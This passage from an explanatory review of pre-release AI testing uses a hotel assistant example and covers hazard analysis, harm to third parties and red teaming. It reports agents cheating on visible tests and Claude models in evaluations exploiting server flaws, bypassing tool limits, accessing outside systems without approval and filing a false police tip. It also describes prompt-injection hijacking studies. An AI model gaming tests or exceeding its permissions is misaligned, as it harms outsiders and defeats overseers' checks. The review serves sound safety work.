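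Cheating can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. When agents knew that work would count if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among those who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

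Testing one agent by itself would miss most of this. If the hotel group later adds agents for housekeeping and room allocation, it should test them together. It would also be wise to keep rejected work out of any record that the other agents read.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers have methods for finding unintended effects before they happen. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the parts of a system, asks how each could fail, and works out what would follow. It commonly scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the scores to decide what to fix first. For the hotel, three rows might look like this:

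| Part and failure | Effect | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Booking search returns the wrong booking | A stranger learns where a guest is staying | 9 | 2 | 4 | 72 |
| Policy page shows last year's breakfast price | A guest pays more than she expected | 3 | 6 | 4 | 72 |
| Handover to staff loses a message | A complaint gets no answer | 5 | 3 | 7 | 105 |

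The list is useful, but ranking failures by product can understate the severe ones. The disclosure ties with the breakfast price and ranks below the lost complaint, even though it could put someone in danger. A team should therefore look at the most severe failures separately, whatever their product.

FMEA also starts from a part that fails, so it can miss accidents in which no part fails. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed this way in 1999. Sensors on its legs gave a false signal when the legs unfolded, as sensitive sensors can. The software treated the signal as a landing, consistent with its instructions, and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

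### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set out in the *STPA Handbook* (2018), starts from the harm and works backwards. It treats a system as a set of control loops, in which a controller acts on a process and receives feedback about the result. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which adapts the method to AI, points out that the controller may be a program, a person or an organisation. A loss can occur in such a system even when every component works properly, as *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) stresses for AI systems.

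The first of STPA's four steps is to name the losses and the hazards, which are system states that can lead to a loss. For refunds, one loss is the hotel or a guest losing money. The hazard is that the total refund for a booking differs from what the hotel owes. Reversing the hazard gives the constraint that the total refund must equal the amount owed.

The second step is to draw the control loop:

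| Part of the loop | For refunds |
| --- | --- |
| Controller | The assistant |
| Control action | A request to refund a certain amount |
| Controlled process | The payment to the guest |
| Feedback | The payment confirmation and the booking record |
| Process model | The information the assistant acts on, such as the price paid and any earlier refunds |

In the third step, the team looks for unsafe control actions. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, divides these into four types, which give the following cases:

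| Type | Unsafe control action |
| --- | --- |
| Not provided | The assistant issues no refund when the hotel itself has cancelled the booking |
| Provided | The assistant issues a refund when the guest has already received one |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The assistant issues the refund before it cancels the room, and the cancellation then fails |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The assistant refunds one room of a two-room booking and stops |

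Each entry includes the circumstances, because a refund is unsafe only in some of them. Thomas (2023), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, gives the example of a car's computer that shifts into park while the car is moving.

The fourth step is to ask why an unsafe action might occur. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) lists causes to check, including late feedback, a wrong process model and conflicting controllers. For the second refund, a team might find two scenarios. In one, the payment system takes 40 seconds to confirm a refund, but the assistant's connection times out after 30. The assistant tries again, and the guest gets $90 twice. In the other, a receptionist refunded the guest that morning, but front desk refunds reach the booking record only overnight, so the assistant doesn't see the first refund and issues another.

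The $200 limit prevents neither scenario, since each payment is below it. If the assistant issues 3,000 refunds a month and one in 500 gets a slow confirmation, six guests a month receive double refunds. The provider can fix the first scenario by giving every request a reference number and having the payment system pay each numbered request only once. To fix the second, the payment system needs to keep a running total for each booking, and both the assistant and the front desk must use that system. The team then repeats the analysis, because a new safeguard can fail too, as when a wrong running total blocks a refund that a guest is owed.

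The same method can describe the GPT-4o launch. OpenAI was the controller, and the unsafe action was releasing the update while it was sycophantic. No test measured sycophancy and the A/B test results were misleading, so OpenAI lacked the feedback that should have prevented the release. An FMEA might also have found the problem, but only if someone had listed "agrees too much" as a way for the model to fail.

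### How well teams foresee unintended effects

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, argue that effects are often called "unintended" only because nobody looked for them. They also report that software teams seldom use STPA because it takes a lot of time and most developers have no training in safety engineering.

The three researchers tried to reduce the work by using a language model, GPT-4o, to help analyze an example chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They listed 20 groups of people with a stake in the chatbot, 145 losses those groups might suffer, and 1,159 hazards that might lead to those losses. The hazard analysis took a few minutes and cost less than $2. They then used the model to help merge similar entries until 50 were left.

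Some of the hazards were obvious, such as incorrect answers. Others surprised the researchers, such as the chatbot recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions. The researchers also found a weakness in a safeguard they had just designed, a dashboard for monitoring the chatbot. Nothing ensured that anyone would check it regularly, or keep checking it after too many notifications.

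The researchers worked through this one example themselves. They didn't compare teams with and without the model, or check the predictions against what later went wrong. A long list of hazards isn't necessarily good foresight, either. At 30 seconds each, reading 1,159 hazards takes almost ten hours, and someone still has to pick the important ones. The researchers designed safeguards for three of their 50 hazards (poor personalisation, missing monitoring, and the lack of a way to withdraw consent), but not for the dangerous trails.

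A hotel group can roughly estimate how many possible effects it has missed by having two people, or a person and a language model, list them separately. Suppose one lists 20 effects, the other lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists, so they have found 25 in total. If all effects were equally easy to think of, the estimated total would be 20 × 15 / 10 = 30, so about five would be missing. The real number is probably higher, because obvious effects tend to appear on both lists.

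Foresight alone is not enough. OpenAI's staff had foreseen sycophancy, but nobody had turned the concern into a test that could stop a launch.

### Six questions for a reviewer

Each of these questions needs evidence beyond the developer's opinion:

| Question | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| What does the system optimise, and what does that stand in for? | A list of its training and business targets, with a second measure for each that training did not use |
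| What happens when users trust a wrong answer? | A trial with deliberate errors, and a count of how many people notice |
| What do its permissions allow? | A list of all it can read, change or send, and a comparison of the records before and after test tasks |
| Which other systems use the same records or act on its output? | A control diagram, and tests with late, missing and conflicting messages |
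| What will change after months of use? | Measurements at launch and on fixed dates afterwards |
| What can someone undo, and how quickly? | A timed rehearsal |

For the second question, suppose the assistant recommends a decision on each refund above $200, and staff make the final choice. The hotel group gives one group of staff 100 past requests with recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and gives a second group the same requests without any:

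| | Recommendation right (80) | Recommendation wrong (20) | All correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff who see recommendations | 78 correct | 9 correct | 87 |
| Staff who don't | 66 correct | 16 correct | 82 |

The recommendations improve the overall result, but they make staff much worse at catching the assistant's mistakes, even though staff check the recommendations for that purpose. The hotel group could ask staff to record their own decision before they see the recommendation. It should then repeat the trial, because the obvious remedies don't always work. Hoffmann cites research in which explaining a system's output made people's biases worse, and in which people who knew more about AI distrusted it too much.

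A reviewer who asked about permissions would have caught the problem with the family's quiet room. To find a free room, the assistant only needs to read the room list. If it can also change any booking, a tester should run the request on a copy of the database and check that only the family's booking has changed. Removing the permission is safer than telling the assistant not to use it.

Effects that take months to appear are the hardest to test before release. After half a year, the reservations staff may have forgotten how to handle a cancellation without the assistant, and the hotel may have cut their number. Switching the assistant off for an occasional day would reveal this. People may also start using a system for something new. OpenAI says that a year before the sycophantic update, it had not seen much use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and that such advice had not been a main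 focus of its safety work.

Whether someone can undo an effect depends on more than the software. The hotel can reverse a mistaken refund, but if the assistant cancels the wrong booking on a busy weekend, another guest may take the room within minutes. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in about a day, but it couldn't take back the advice users had already received. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 unverified user reports of misbehaving agents. A language model classified 40.7% of them as doing no real damage and 3.4% as irreversible or critical. The assistant should ask a person before taking any action that can't be undone.

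## Questions about harm to people who do not use the system

Most product testing would leave out people who are affected by a system but don't use it. Suppose a hotel's AI assistant gives a family a quiet room, and another guest ends up above the bar as a result. That guest never spoke to the assistant. If she complains to the front desk about the noise, nobody there will connect it with the family's chat.

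### Why product tests miss third parties

Companies learn about faults mainly from their users, who file bug reports, rate answers, take part in A/B tests and abandon products they dislike. Third parties do none of these things, and they haven't agreed to any terms. A user who dislikes the terms can stop using the assistant, but other people can't stop that user from typing their names into it.

A feature can therefore score well because its burden falls on someone else. Suppose the hotel group lets the assistant grant early check-in whenever the room list shows an empty room, and guests' average rating rises from 4.2 to 4.4 stars. An empty room may still be dirty. If the assistant grants 1,500 early check-ins a month, and each one takes eight minutes of a cleaner's time in detours and rushing, the cleaners lose 200 hours a month. An A/B test on guests' ratings would show the improvement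 but not the cleaners' lost time.

Safeguards aimed at users can miss third parties too. In 2023, students at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nudes, which then spread through group chats. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, point out that the girls never used the app, so controls that depend on who the user is could not protect them. They recommend restricting what such a tool will produce. (The EU has since banned these apps.)

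### Who gets hurt in recorded incidents

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, studied 499 incidents from two public collections, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. All involved AI that generates text, images, audio or video. Two of the researchers classified each incident by who was harmed, the kind of harm and what had gone wrong. Most incidents harmed people or organisations that had not interacted with the AI system, such as the subject of a fake video.

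Malicious use contributed to 198 of the incidents, or 40%, more than any other cause. Outsiders suffered mostly from malicious use or from AI use that was hidden or unwanted. For users and developers, the most common cause was false information that the AI had made up, so testing a model's accuracy mainly protects its users.

One coding rule may have raised the outsiders' share. When an incident involved more than two harms, the researchers kept only the two most severe, and they judged severity partly by the size of the group affected. If an incident hurt one user, a profession and society at large, the count could therefore leave out the user.

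Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied the 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database in March 2025, which involved AI of all kinds. The public suffered harm in 39% of them, users in 35% and vulnerable people in 34%. These groups overlap, so the percentages can't be added. "The public" means people harmed in ordinary civic life that they can't opt out of, such as walking down a street or visiting a hospital. A separate category, "participants", covers people who encounter an AI system because they are doing something else, such as applying for a job.

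Velázquez and colleagues had reached a very different result in 2024. They used language models to classify 639 incident reports, again about AI of all kinds, and found that the vast majority described harm to the person directly interacting with the system. They also found that most of the harm was not malicious.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of AI. When a driver-assistance system fails, it often hurts the driver, who is its user, while a deepfake usually hurts the person it depicts or deceives. The data from Richards and colleagues partly support this. Users suffered harm in 76% of the incidents where a large technology company had both developed and deployed the system, a group that includes 41 Tesla crashes. Deepfakes were involved in 80% of the incidents where nobody could identify the developer or the deployer.

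The kind of AI probably isn't the whole explanation, because Richards and colleagues also covered all kinds of AI and found harm to users in only 35% of incidents. The studies also classify people differently. A job applicant rejected by a screening program has in one sense interacted with it, but she didn't choose it and may not know it exists. Researchers who count such applicants as users will get a different total from those who don't, even if they read the same reports.

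Like Hoffmann's counts, these shares reflect what journalists choose to report, not how often AI harms people. Almost all the reports in the AI Incident Database are in English. Li and colleagues suspect that deepfakes are over-represented, while people who secretly use AI at work or in their studies rarely appear. Both of their sources define an incident as a single event, which excludes harm that builds up slowly. Some of that harm falls on outsiders, such as illustrators who gradually lose work, and some on users, such as people who become dependent on a chatbot. The direction of the overall bias is therefore unclear. The studies still show that harm to outsiders is well documented and takes many forms, which is enough reason to test for it.

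Incident reports can also show where in a system the harm arose. Jiao and colleagues coded 1,331 incidents involving children by main cause, and traced 779 to how people deployed, governed or designed the product, 297 to misuse and 196 to the model's technical failures. The coders agreed only moderately on causes, so the researchers treat these counts as provisional. In one case, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues consider the error ordinary, but it became serious because nobody had to confirm the alarm before the police responded. A test of the detector alone would not have shown that this step was missing.

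### What companies disclose to investors

A company has more reason to look for a harm that could cost it money. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examined this by comparing AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to investors. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. The researchers collected 9,001 AI incidents from 2016 to September 2026 and 18,229 filings by 328 companies, and used language models to sort both into 24 types of risk. They then checked whether a company had disclosed the type of risk behind each incident, either before the incident or in its next filing.

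Misuse accounted for 43% of the 9,001 incidents. Most incidents didn't involve a company that files with the SEC, however, and the researchers could compare only 1,901 with filings from before and after. Misuse made up just 8% of these, partly because many reports of misuse don't name the company behind the AI system. The following figures therefore say little about most misuse:

| Kind of incident | Number compared | Share whose risk type the company disclosed |
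| --- | --- | --- |
| System failures, such as errors and security flaws | 796 | 67% |
| Harms to society, such as disinformation and concentration of power | 169 | 2% |
| All kinds | 1,901 | 50% |

In one of the undisclosed incidents, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, a loss that investors in Google's parent company were unlikely to notice. Even when companies disclosed a risk, they often named only themselves as harmed, for example through lawsuits or lost revenue. This was true of the relevant passages for 245 of 383 disclosed incidents involving AI safety, failures and limitations. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of all the incidents compared.

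This is indirect evidence about what companies test. SEC filings exist to inform investors, so a company could study its effects on news sites carefully and still have no reason to mention them. Allmendinger and colleagues also can't tell whether an undisclosed harm cost the company nothing or had a cost that the company didn't report. But the pattern fits companies' incentives. A manager will find it hard to justify paying someone to measure a harm that never reaches the company's accounts. Measuring it may even be risky, since a written finding could later help someone sue.

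Li and colleagues conclude that people who don't use a system often have only slow and indirect ways to seek redress, such as the lawsuits over copyrighted training data, and that developers therefore feel little pressure to check for harm to them. Richards and colleagues found only five reports in the AI Incident Database that recorded an official, proactive response from a developer or deployer. They also found tentative evidence that organisations got more substantial responses than individual users did.

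Outside pressure can change these incentives. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Disclosure of harms to whole groups, such as discrimination and toxic content, also rose from 15% of incidents before 2024 to 97% since. Disclosure of harms to society rose only from 1% to 4%. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest this is because discrimination has identifiable victims who can complain or seek compensation, while disinformation affects everyone a little and gives hardly anyone a claim. They propose requiring companies to disclose harm to others even when it doesn't affect their profits, or having public authorities impose fines that make such harm a financial risk.

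### When the test itself harms outsiders

A review can also harm third parties before the system is released. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where its Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data behind a fee or access token, and bypassed the limits of a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and said the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

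On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the site's tip form, writing that it might have information about a killing. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the site gave no description of the killer. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

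The website's records show the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The police said in their statement that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators", and they called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic's description of the impact as minimal seems fair for this case, but that was because of the website's spam filter. Without the filter, a detective might have spent a day on the tip or told a family that there was a new witness.

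Other tests did more serious damage. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 test runs by the UK's AI Security Institute, a Claude model took actions that affected real people and organisations without the testers' approval. In four further incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during security evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. One of the four incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August.

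Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. A test on copied pages may miss problems that appear only on real websites, but cutting access is still a sensible default when the people who run those websites don't know about the test and can't refuse it.

The hotel group could make the same kind of mistake on a smaller scale. If it runs its 3,000 test conversations on the live booking system, the assistant may cancel real guests' bookings, and a test of the handover could send the reservations staff large numbers of fake complaints. The tests should use a copy of the database with invented guests, and a payment tool that moves no money. Telling the model that it is in a test isn't enough. Before the first run, someone should check that the test system can't reach the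 live database, the payment service or the internet. Afterwards, someone should read the records for actions that went beyond the plan.

### Questions about third parties, applied to the hotel

Five questions cover most of what a reviewer needs to know about third parties. The answers below are for people whom guests name in their messages and for hotel staff:

| Question | People named in messages | Hotel staff |
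| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is affected without choosing it? | Travelling companions, children, the man in the next room | Cleaners, and receptionists whom guests complain about |
| Do they know? | Almost never | They notice extra work, but perhaps not its cause |
| Can they object or get redress? | Not through a chat that requires a booking | Through a manager, who may have chosen the system |
| What do many small harms add up to? | 24,000 names a year in stored chats | 200 hours of extra work a month |
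| Who pays? | The person named, if a record is wrong or leaks | The cleaners, unless the hotel pays for more hours |

The first question needs some judgement, since almost any successful product affects people who didn't choose it. If the assistant is so good that it draws guests away from a rival hotel, the rival loses business, but most people would call that fair competition. The reviewer should look for people who lose something they have a reasonable claim to, such as their privacy, their pay or a fair hearing. The same person can be a third party in one situation and not in another. A receptionist who approves refunds above $200 is operating the system, but she is a third party when a guest complains about her in the chat.

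An assistant can also harm people named in messages. Suppose a guest writes that Daniel Novak in room 412 was drunk and shouted all night. The assistant apologises, refunds her $60 and adds the note "drunk, aggressive" to Novak's booking. The refund may well be right, but the noise may have come from room 414. The next time Novak books, a receptionist reads the note and asks him for a deposit, and he has no idea why. Testing the assistant on a copy of the database would reveal this note, just as it would reveal a moved guest. The assistant could instead pass the complaint to staff, who can speak to Novak before they write anything about him.

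To estimate how many people this affects, staff could read 500 old chats. If 20 of them name someone other than the guest, that is 4%, or about 2,000 of the 50,000 conversations a month. Telling those people would mean finding their contact details, so the hotel group would collect more data about people who never dealt with it. It would do better to remove names it doesn't need and delete chats after 30 days. It would then hold about 2,000 names at any time, instead of 24,000 after a year.

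The hotel group can test how it handles the complaints that remain. It could ask someone without a booking to get a false statement about himself corrected, and time how long it takes. Jiao and colleagues note that a harmed child is often not the person who accepted the terms or who can seek redress, and Novak is in the same position. He can't use a complaints form that requires the chat's reference number, because only the other guest has it.

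The hotel group can ask its staff. An hour with six cleaners would probably reveal the early check-in problem before anyone had measured it, as long as their manager isn't in the room. The group could then try the feature in half of its hotels and compare cleaners' overtime and missed breaks as well as guests' ratings. It can also run a metamorphic test on complaints about receptionists, changing the receptionist's name from Mark to Marek and checking that the assistant's summary for the manager is no harsher.

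Harms that seem too small to matter individually can add up. Li and colleagues describe magazines that closed their online submission forms because so many people had sent in poor AI-written stories. Each story takes an editor only a few minutes to deal with, and no developer would delay a release over one. A reviewer should therefore multiply the harm to each person by the expected number of cases, and repeat the calculation if use of the system grows. For example, an extra eight minutes of work may seem trivial to the manager who approves an early check-in, but over many cases the extra work can total 200 hours, which is more than a full-time job.

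Paying for that time at $20 an hour would cost the hotel group $4,000 a month. The cost would then appear in the same accounts as the benefit, so a manager could decide whether 0.2 stars are worth the money. If the group doesn't pay, the cleaners lose their breaks and the accounts show no cost for the feature. The group could also limit early check-in to rooms that a cleaner has already marked as ready. Fewer guests would get their rooms early, but the cleaners could finish their rounds in the usual order.

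## Red teaming before release

The questions about attackers, side effects and bystanders give the hotel group a list of things that might go wrong. Before release, a red team acts as an adversary, trying to make those things happen and looking for failures that aren't on the list.

### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. The US military used the name "red team" during the Cold War, when the presumed enemy was the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency began using red teams to test the security of classified computer systems. Penetration tests later grew into wider exercises that might include tricking an employee or walking into the building.

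AI red teams also look for harmful behaviour that can occur without a security breach. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 2,000 volunteers tried to get large language models to produce harmful content at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023. Deciding whether a tester has succeeded often takes judgement. A tester who opens a password file has plainly succeeded, but reasonable people may disagree about whether the hotel assistant causes harm by telling an angry guest that her complaint sounds exaggerated.

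Flaws in AI models are also often harder to repair than those in conventional software. A programmer can often close a security hole by changing a few lines of code, but a developer who trains a model to refuse a harmful request may find that a slightly different wording still works. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, note that researchers have studied images that fool classifiers for over a decade and made little progress on a general defence. A few conventional security flaws also lack a general fix. For example, engineers can only block known attacks on Spectre, a weakness in modern processors, and make new ones harder to carry out.

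Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teams and conventional red teams should merge, since an attacker will exploit a weakness in either the model or the software around it. They drew on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about conventional ones. None of the conventional teams had attacked an AI component, and none of the AI teams reported scanning the surrounding system for weaknesses.

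### Microsoft's experience with 100 products

Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 generative AI products by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) presents eight lessons from this work.

"Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products" advises starting with the damage a system could do and working backwards to the ways someone might cause it. The possible damage depends on what the system can do and where people use it. The same model is riskier when it summarises patients' records than when it helps someone write a story. A small model may not understand encoded messages, in which case testing it with them wastes time.

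Simple attacks often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, or better, and the weak point may be outside the model. One video-processing product contained an outdated component, and an attacker could have used a specially made video file to reach Microsoft's internal resources. Testing the model's answers would not have found this flaw. The product's developers updated the component and isolated it from the network. Language models also make some old security problems worse, because they cannot reliably distinguish their instructions from text they are only supposed to read. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that if a model receives private information along with text from an untrusted source, one must assume it will reveal the information.

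"Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products" distinguishes red teaming from safety benchmarking, which can only measure harms that someone has already defined. In one operation, Microsoft's red team connected a language model to speech software to see whether it could run a telephone scam from start to finish. Microsoft built a tool called PyRIT to generate and score attacks automatically, but people still choose the risks, judge specialist subjects such as medicine, and notice when an answer would upset someone in distress.

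Harms of this kind are common but hard to measure. To test an image generator for gender bias, the team requested 50 images for each description, such as a secretary talking to a boss, and labelled the people in them by hand. A single biased image would have shown little about how often the problem occurs. The last lesson is that the work never ends, because a company can only try to make an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker.

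These lessons come from Microsoft's account of its own products. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how many faults the red team found, how many it missed or how many the company repaired, so the paper is better evidence about how to search for faults than about how many a red team finds.

### The steps of an exercise

The earlier parts of the review set the scope of red teaming. Each threat profile becomes a goal with a definition of success, such as "the assistant reveals a guest's hotel or dates to someone who hasn't logged in". Without such definitions, testers may count harmless answers as failures. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined ten requests that an earlier study had used to test whether models break OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged that answering would clearly break the rules for only one request,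 was borderline for seven and was plainly acceptable for two. The testers and the company also agree on rules of engagement, which cover what is off limits, whom to tell about a serious finding and what the testers may publish.

The company then chooses the testers. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six well-known exercises from the early years of chatbots. The testers included teams of chosen experts, crowds of paid workers or volunteers, and language models that attacked other models. Two projects continued testing for six or seven months before release. Crowd members spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task and tended to stay with harms that were easy to produce, but a crowd can include people whom a company would never hire. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a US exercise from late 2024, open to all residents, that enrolled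 457 people to test three models.

Testers should have at least as much access as the imagined attacker. It often makes sense to give some testers more, such as the assistant's written instructions, because a real attacker may have months to work these out. Testing a version without its safeguards can also show how much the system relies on them.

Red teamers usually begin the search by hand, trying different approaches, following up on odd answers and combining small weaknesses. When an approach looks promising, they can use a program to produce hundreds of variations and run each one many times.

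Someone then has to grade the results, and an automatic grader can distort a comparison between systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the grader correctly classifies about 80% of each system's answers. For the first system, it catches 90% of harmful answers but also flags 30% of harmless ones, so the reported attack success rate is 60%. For the second, it catches 76% of harmful answers and flags 16% of harmless ones, so the reported rate is 46%. The first system therefore looks 14 percentage points worse, although the two are equally safe. In a large public challenge run by Gray Swan, the UK's AI Security Institute helped calibrate the automatic grader, and its staff reviewed appeals by hand.

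For each confirmed failure, the team repeats the conversation to see how often the failure occurs. It also records who could be hurt, how badly, and how much skill it took to trigger the failure. A failure is usually worse if an ordinary user can trigger it by accident than if it takes an hour of deliberate effort.

After a repair, the testers need to try new wordings as well as the original one, since the repair may block only the example they reported. They should also send ordinary requests to check that the assistant hasn't begun to refuse honest guests. Microsoft prepared its Phi-3 models for release through several such rounds of attack and repair.

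### Two public exercises

The *Challenge Report* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, describes a January 2026 exercise in which more than 80 testers from 14 Asia-Pacific countries had three hours to extract secret text from seven simulated applications. The testers, who included linguists and sociologists, attacked each application in English and in a language of their own country. Each tester had a different secret to find, so a program could check each success exactly. This avoids the problem of grading, but it only works for leaks. IMDA's 2024 exercise looked for harmful stereotypes, which no program can check that way.

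| Kind of attack | Success in English | Success in regional languages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploiting gaps between languages | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Unusual spelling or encoding | 21.6% | 52.5% |
| Appeals to politeness, authority or custom | 37.6% | 26.3% |
| Disguising the request as another task | 46.3% | 47.3% |

IMDA concludes that protections developed in English are not enough for other languages. The second row strongly supports this, but the third shows the opposite and the last shows almost no difference. The overall rates are also a poor guide to real products, because some of the applications were designed to be easy to break. For example, one had hidden instructions that described security as not a concern.

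The exercise gives a good reason to repeat tests. One tester extracted a secret on the first attempt in Khmer but needed 58 attempts with the same question in English, so a reviewer who stopped after ten English attempts would have recorded a pass.

A much larger competition tested whether attackers could hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in an email, web page or other material that the agents read. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, a centre within NIST, reports that over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once, but some failed far more often than others, and the more capable models were not always safer. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the less resistant ones, but seldom the other way round. The hotel group should therefore assume that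 someone can hijack its assistant, and limit what a hijacked assistant could do.

### Why success rates are hard to compare

An attack success rate depends on how many attempts the testers make. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study in which a new attack method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests, compared with 31% for an older one. But the researchers had picked the most promising of 392 answers to each request for the new method, and had used only one answer for the old method. A request with a 1% chance of succeeding on each try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. In their own experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, without any special method. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests, whereas an earlier study had reported 31% for a single attempt.

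The testers' instructions also matter. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, then had one model attack itself and four others, changing only the instructions. Over about 20,800 usable attacks, the success rate was 21.7% when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. It was 15.1% when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they didn't. All the instructions came from five templates, so other differences between the templates may explain part of these results. Human testers may also react differently. A cautious team could still give the full definitions to its graders and looser instructions to some of its testers.

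Chouldechova and colleagues limit their criticism to comparisons. A red team that finds one way to get a stranger's booking has proved that it is possible, whatever the success rate. The hotel group may not need to know more before it orders a repair.

Finding no harms is much weaker evidence than finding one. Feffer and colleagues (2026) conclude that an exercise can't rule out harms its instructions didn't cover. The testers may also have lacked the time or skill to find the harms the instructions did cover. The best response is to measure the testers' performance, as Kaur recommends, by having them attack a system with a known fault.

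### Is it for show?

Feffer and colleagues warned in a 2024 survey that treating red teaming as an answer to every worry about AI comes close to "security theater", measures that reassure people without protecting them. Red teamers found harmful or risky behaviour in all six exercises the survey covered, and none of the exercises led to a decision not to release the model. A developer can reasonably release a model after repairing its faults, so this alone doesn't prove the exercises were for show. But readers often couldn't tell whether the repairs had worked. Specific examples of the behaviour were published for only half of the exercises, and the full cost was published for none.

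Later documents have similar gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a company framework that mentions tests by internal teams and outside experts but gives no details of the process, the expertise required or the methods. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a US government red-teaming report that remained unpublished. The Department of Commerce and NIST declined to comment.

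Companies have a fair reason to withhold some details, because publishing a working attack would help attackers. This doesn't justify leaving out who did the testing, for how long and with what instructions. A company can also show that it takes an exercise seriously by deciding beforehand which findings would delay the release and who has the authority to delay it. Majumdar and colleagues call red teaming performative when nobody tracks the findings, fixes the problems and checks the fixes.

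Their main criticism is that AI red teams concentrate on a model's answers and neglect the people and organisations around it. They want red teams to question every stage of a system's life, from the first idea to its retirement. At the hotel, such a team would ask whether guests need an AI assistant at all, and it might notice that early check-in takes up 200 hours of the cleaners' time each month, which testers would miss if they read only the assistant's answers.

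But if red teaming covers every kind of critical thinking, a company could claim to have red-teamed a product that nobody has attacked. The 2024 survey had already found the term too vague to support regulation. It seems better to use the term only for adversarial testing of the whole system, and to examine effects on staff and society in an impact assessment with its own evidence.

### Harm to the testers

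Unlike content moderators, who look at disturbing material, red teamers have to help create it, sometimes by playing an abuser or a racist for hours. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that red teamers have described guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts. It also cites a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people showed physical signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a character they knew wasn't real. Gillespie and colleagues found little research on red teamers, so it is unknown how common lasting harm is.

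*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports that Anthropic's paid testers generally enjoyed the work. They received specific warnings, could preview and skip upsetting conversations when reviewing other people's work, and were paid for their time rather than for meeting a quota. If nobody uses the on-call therapist, organisers should be careful about assuming that testers are fine. Gillespie and colleagues point out that people may be afraid to ask for help or may not realise they need it.

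### What the report must contain

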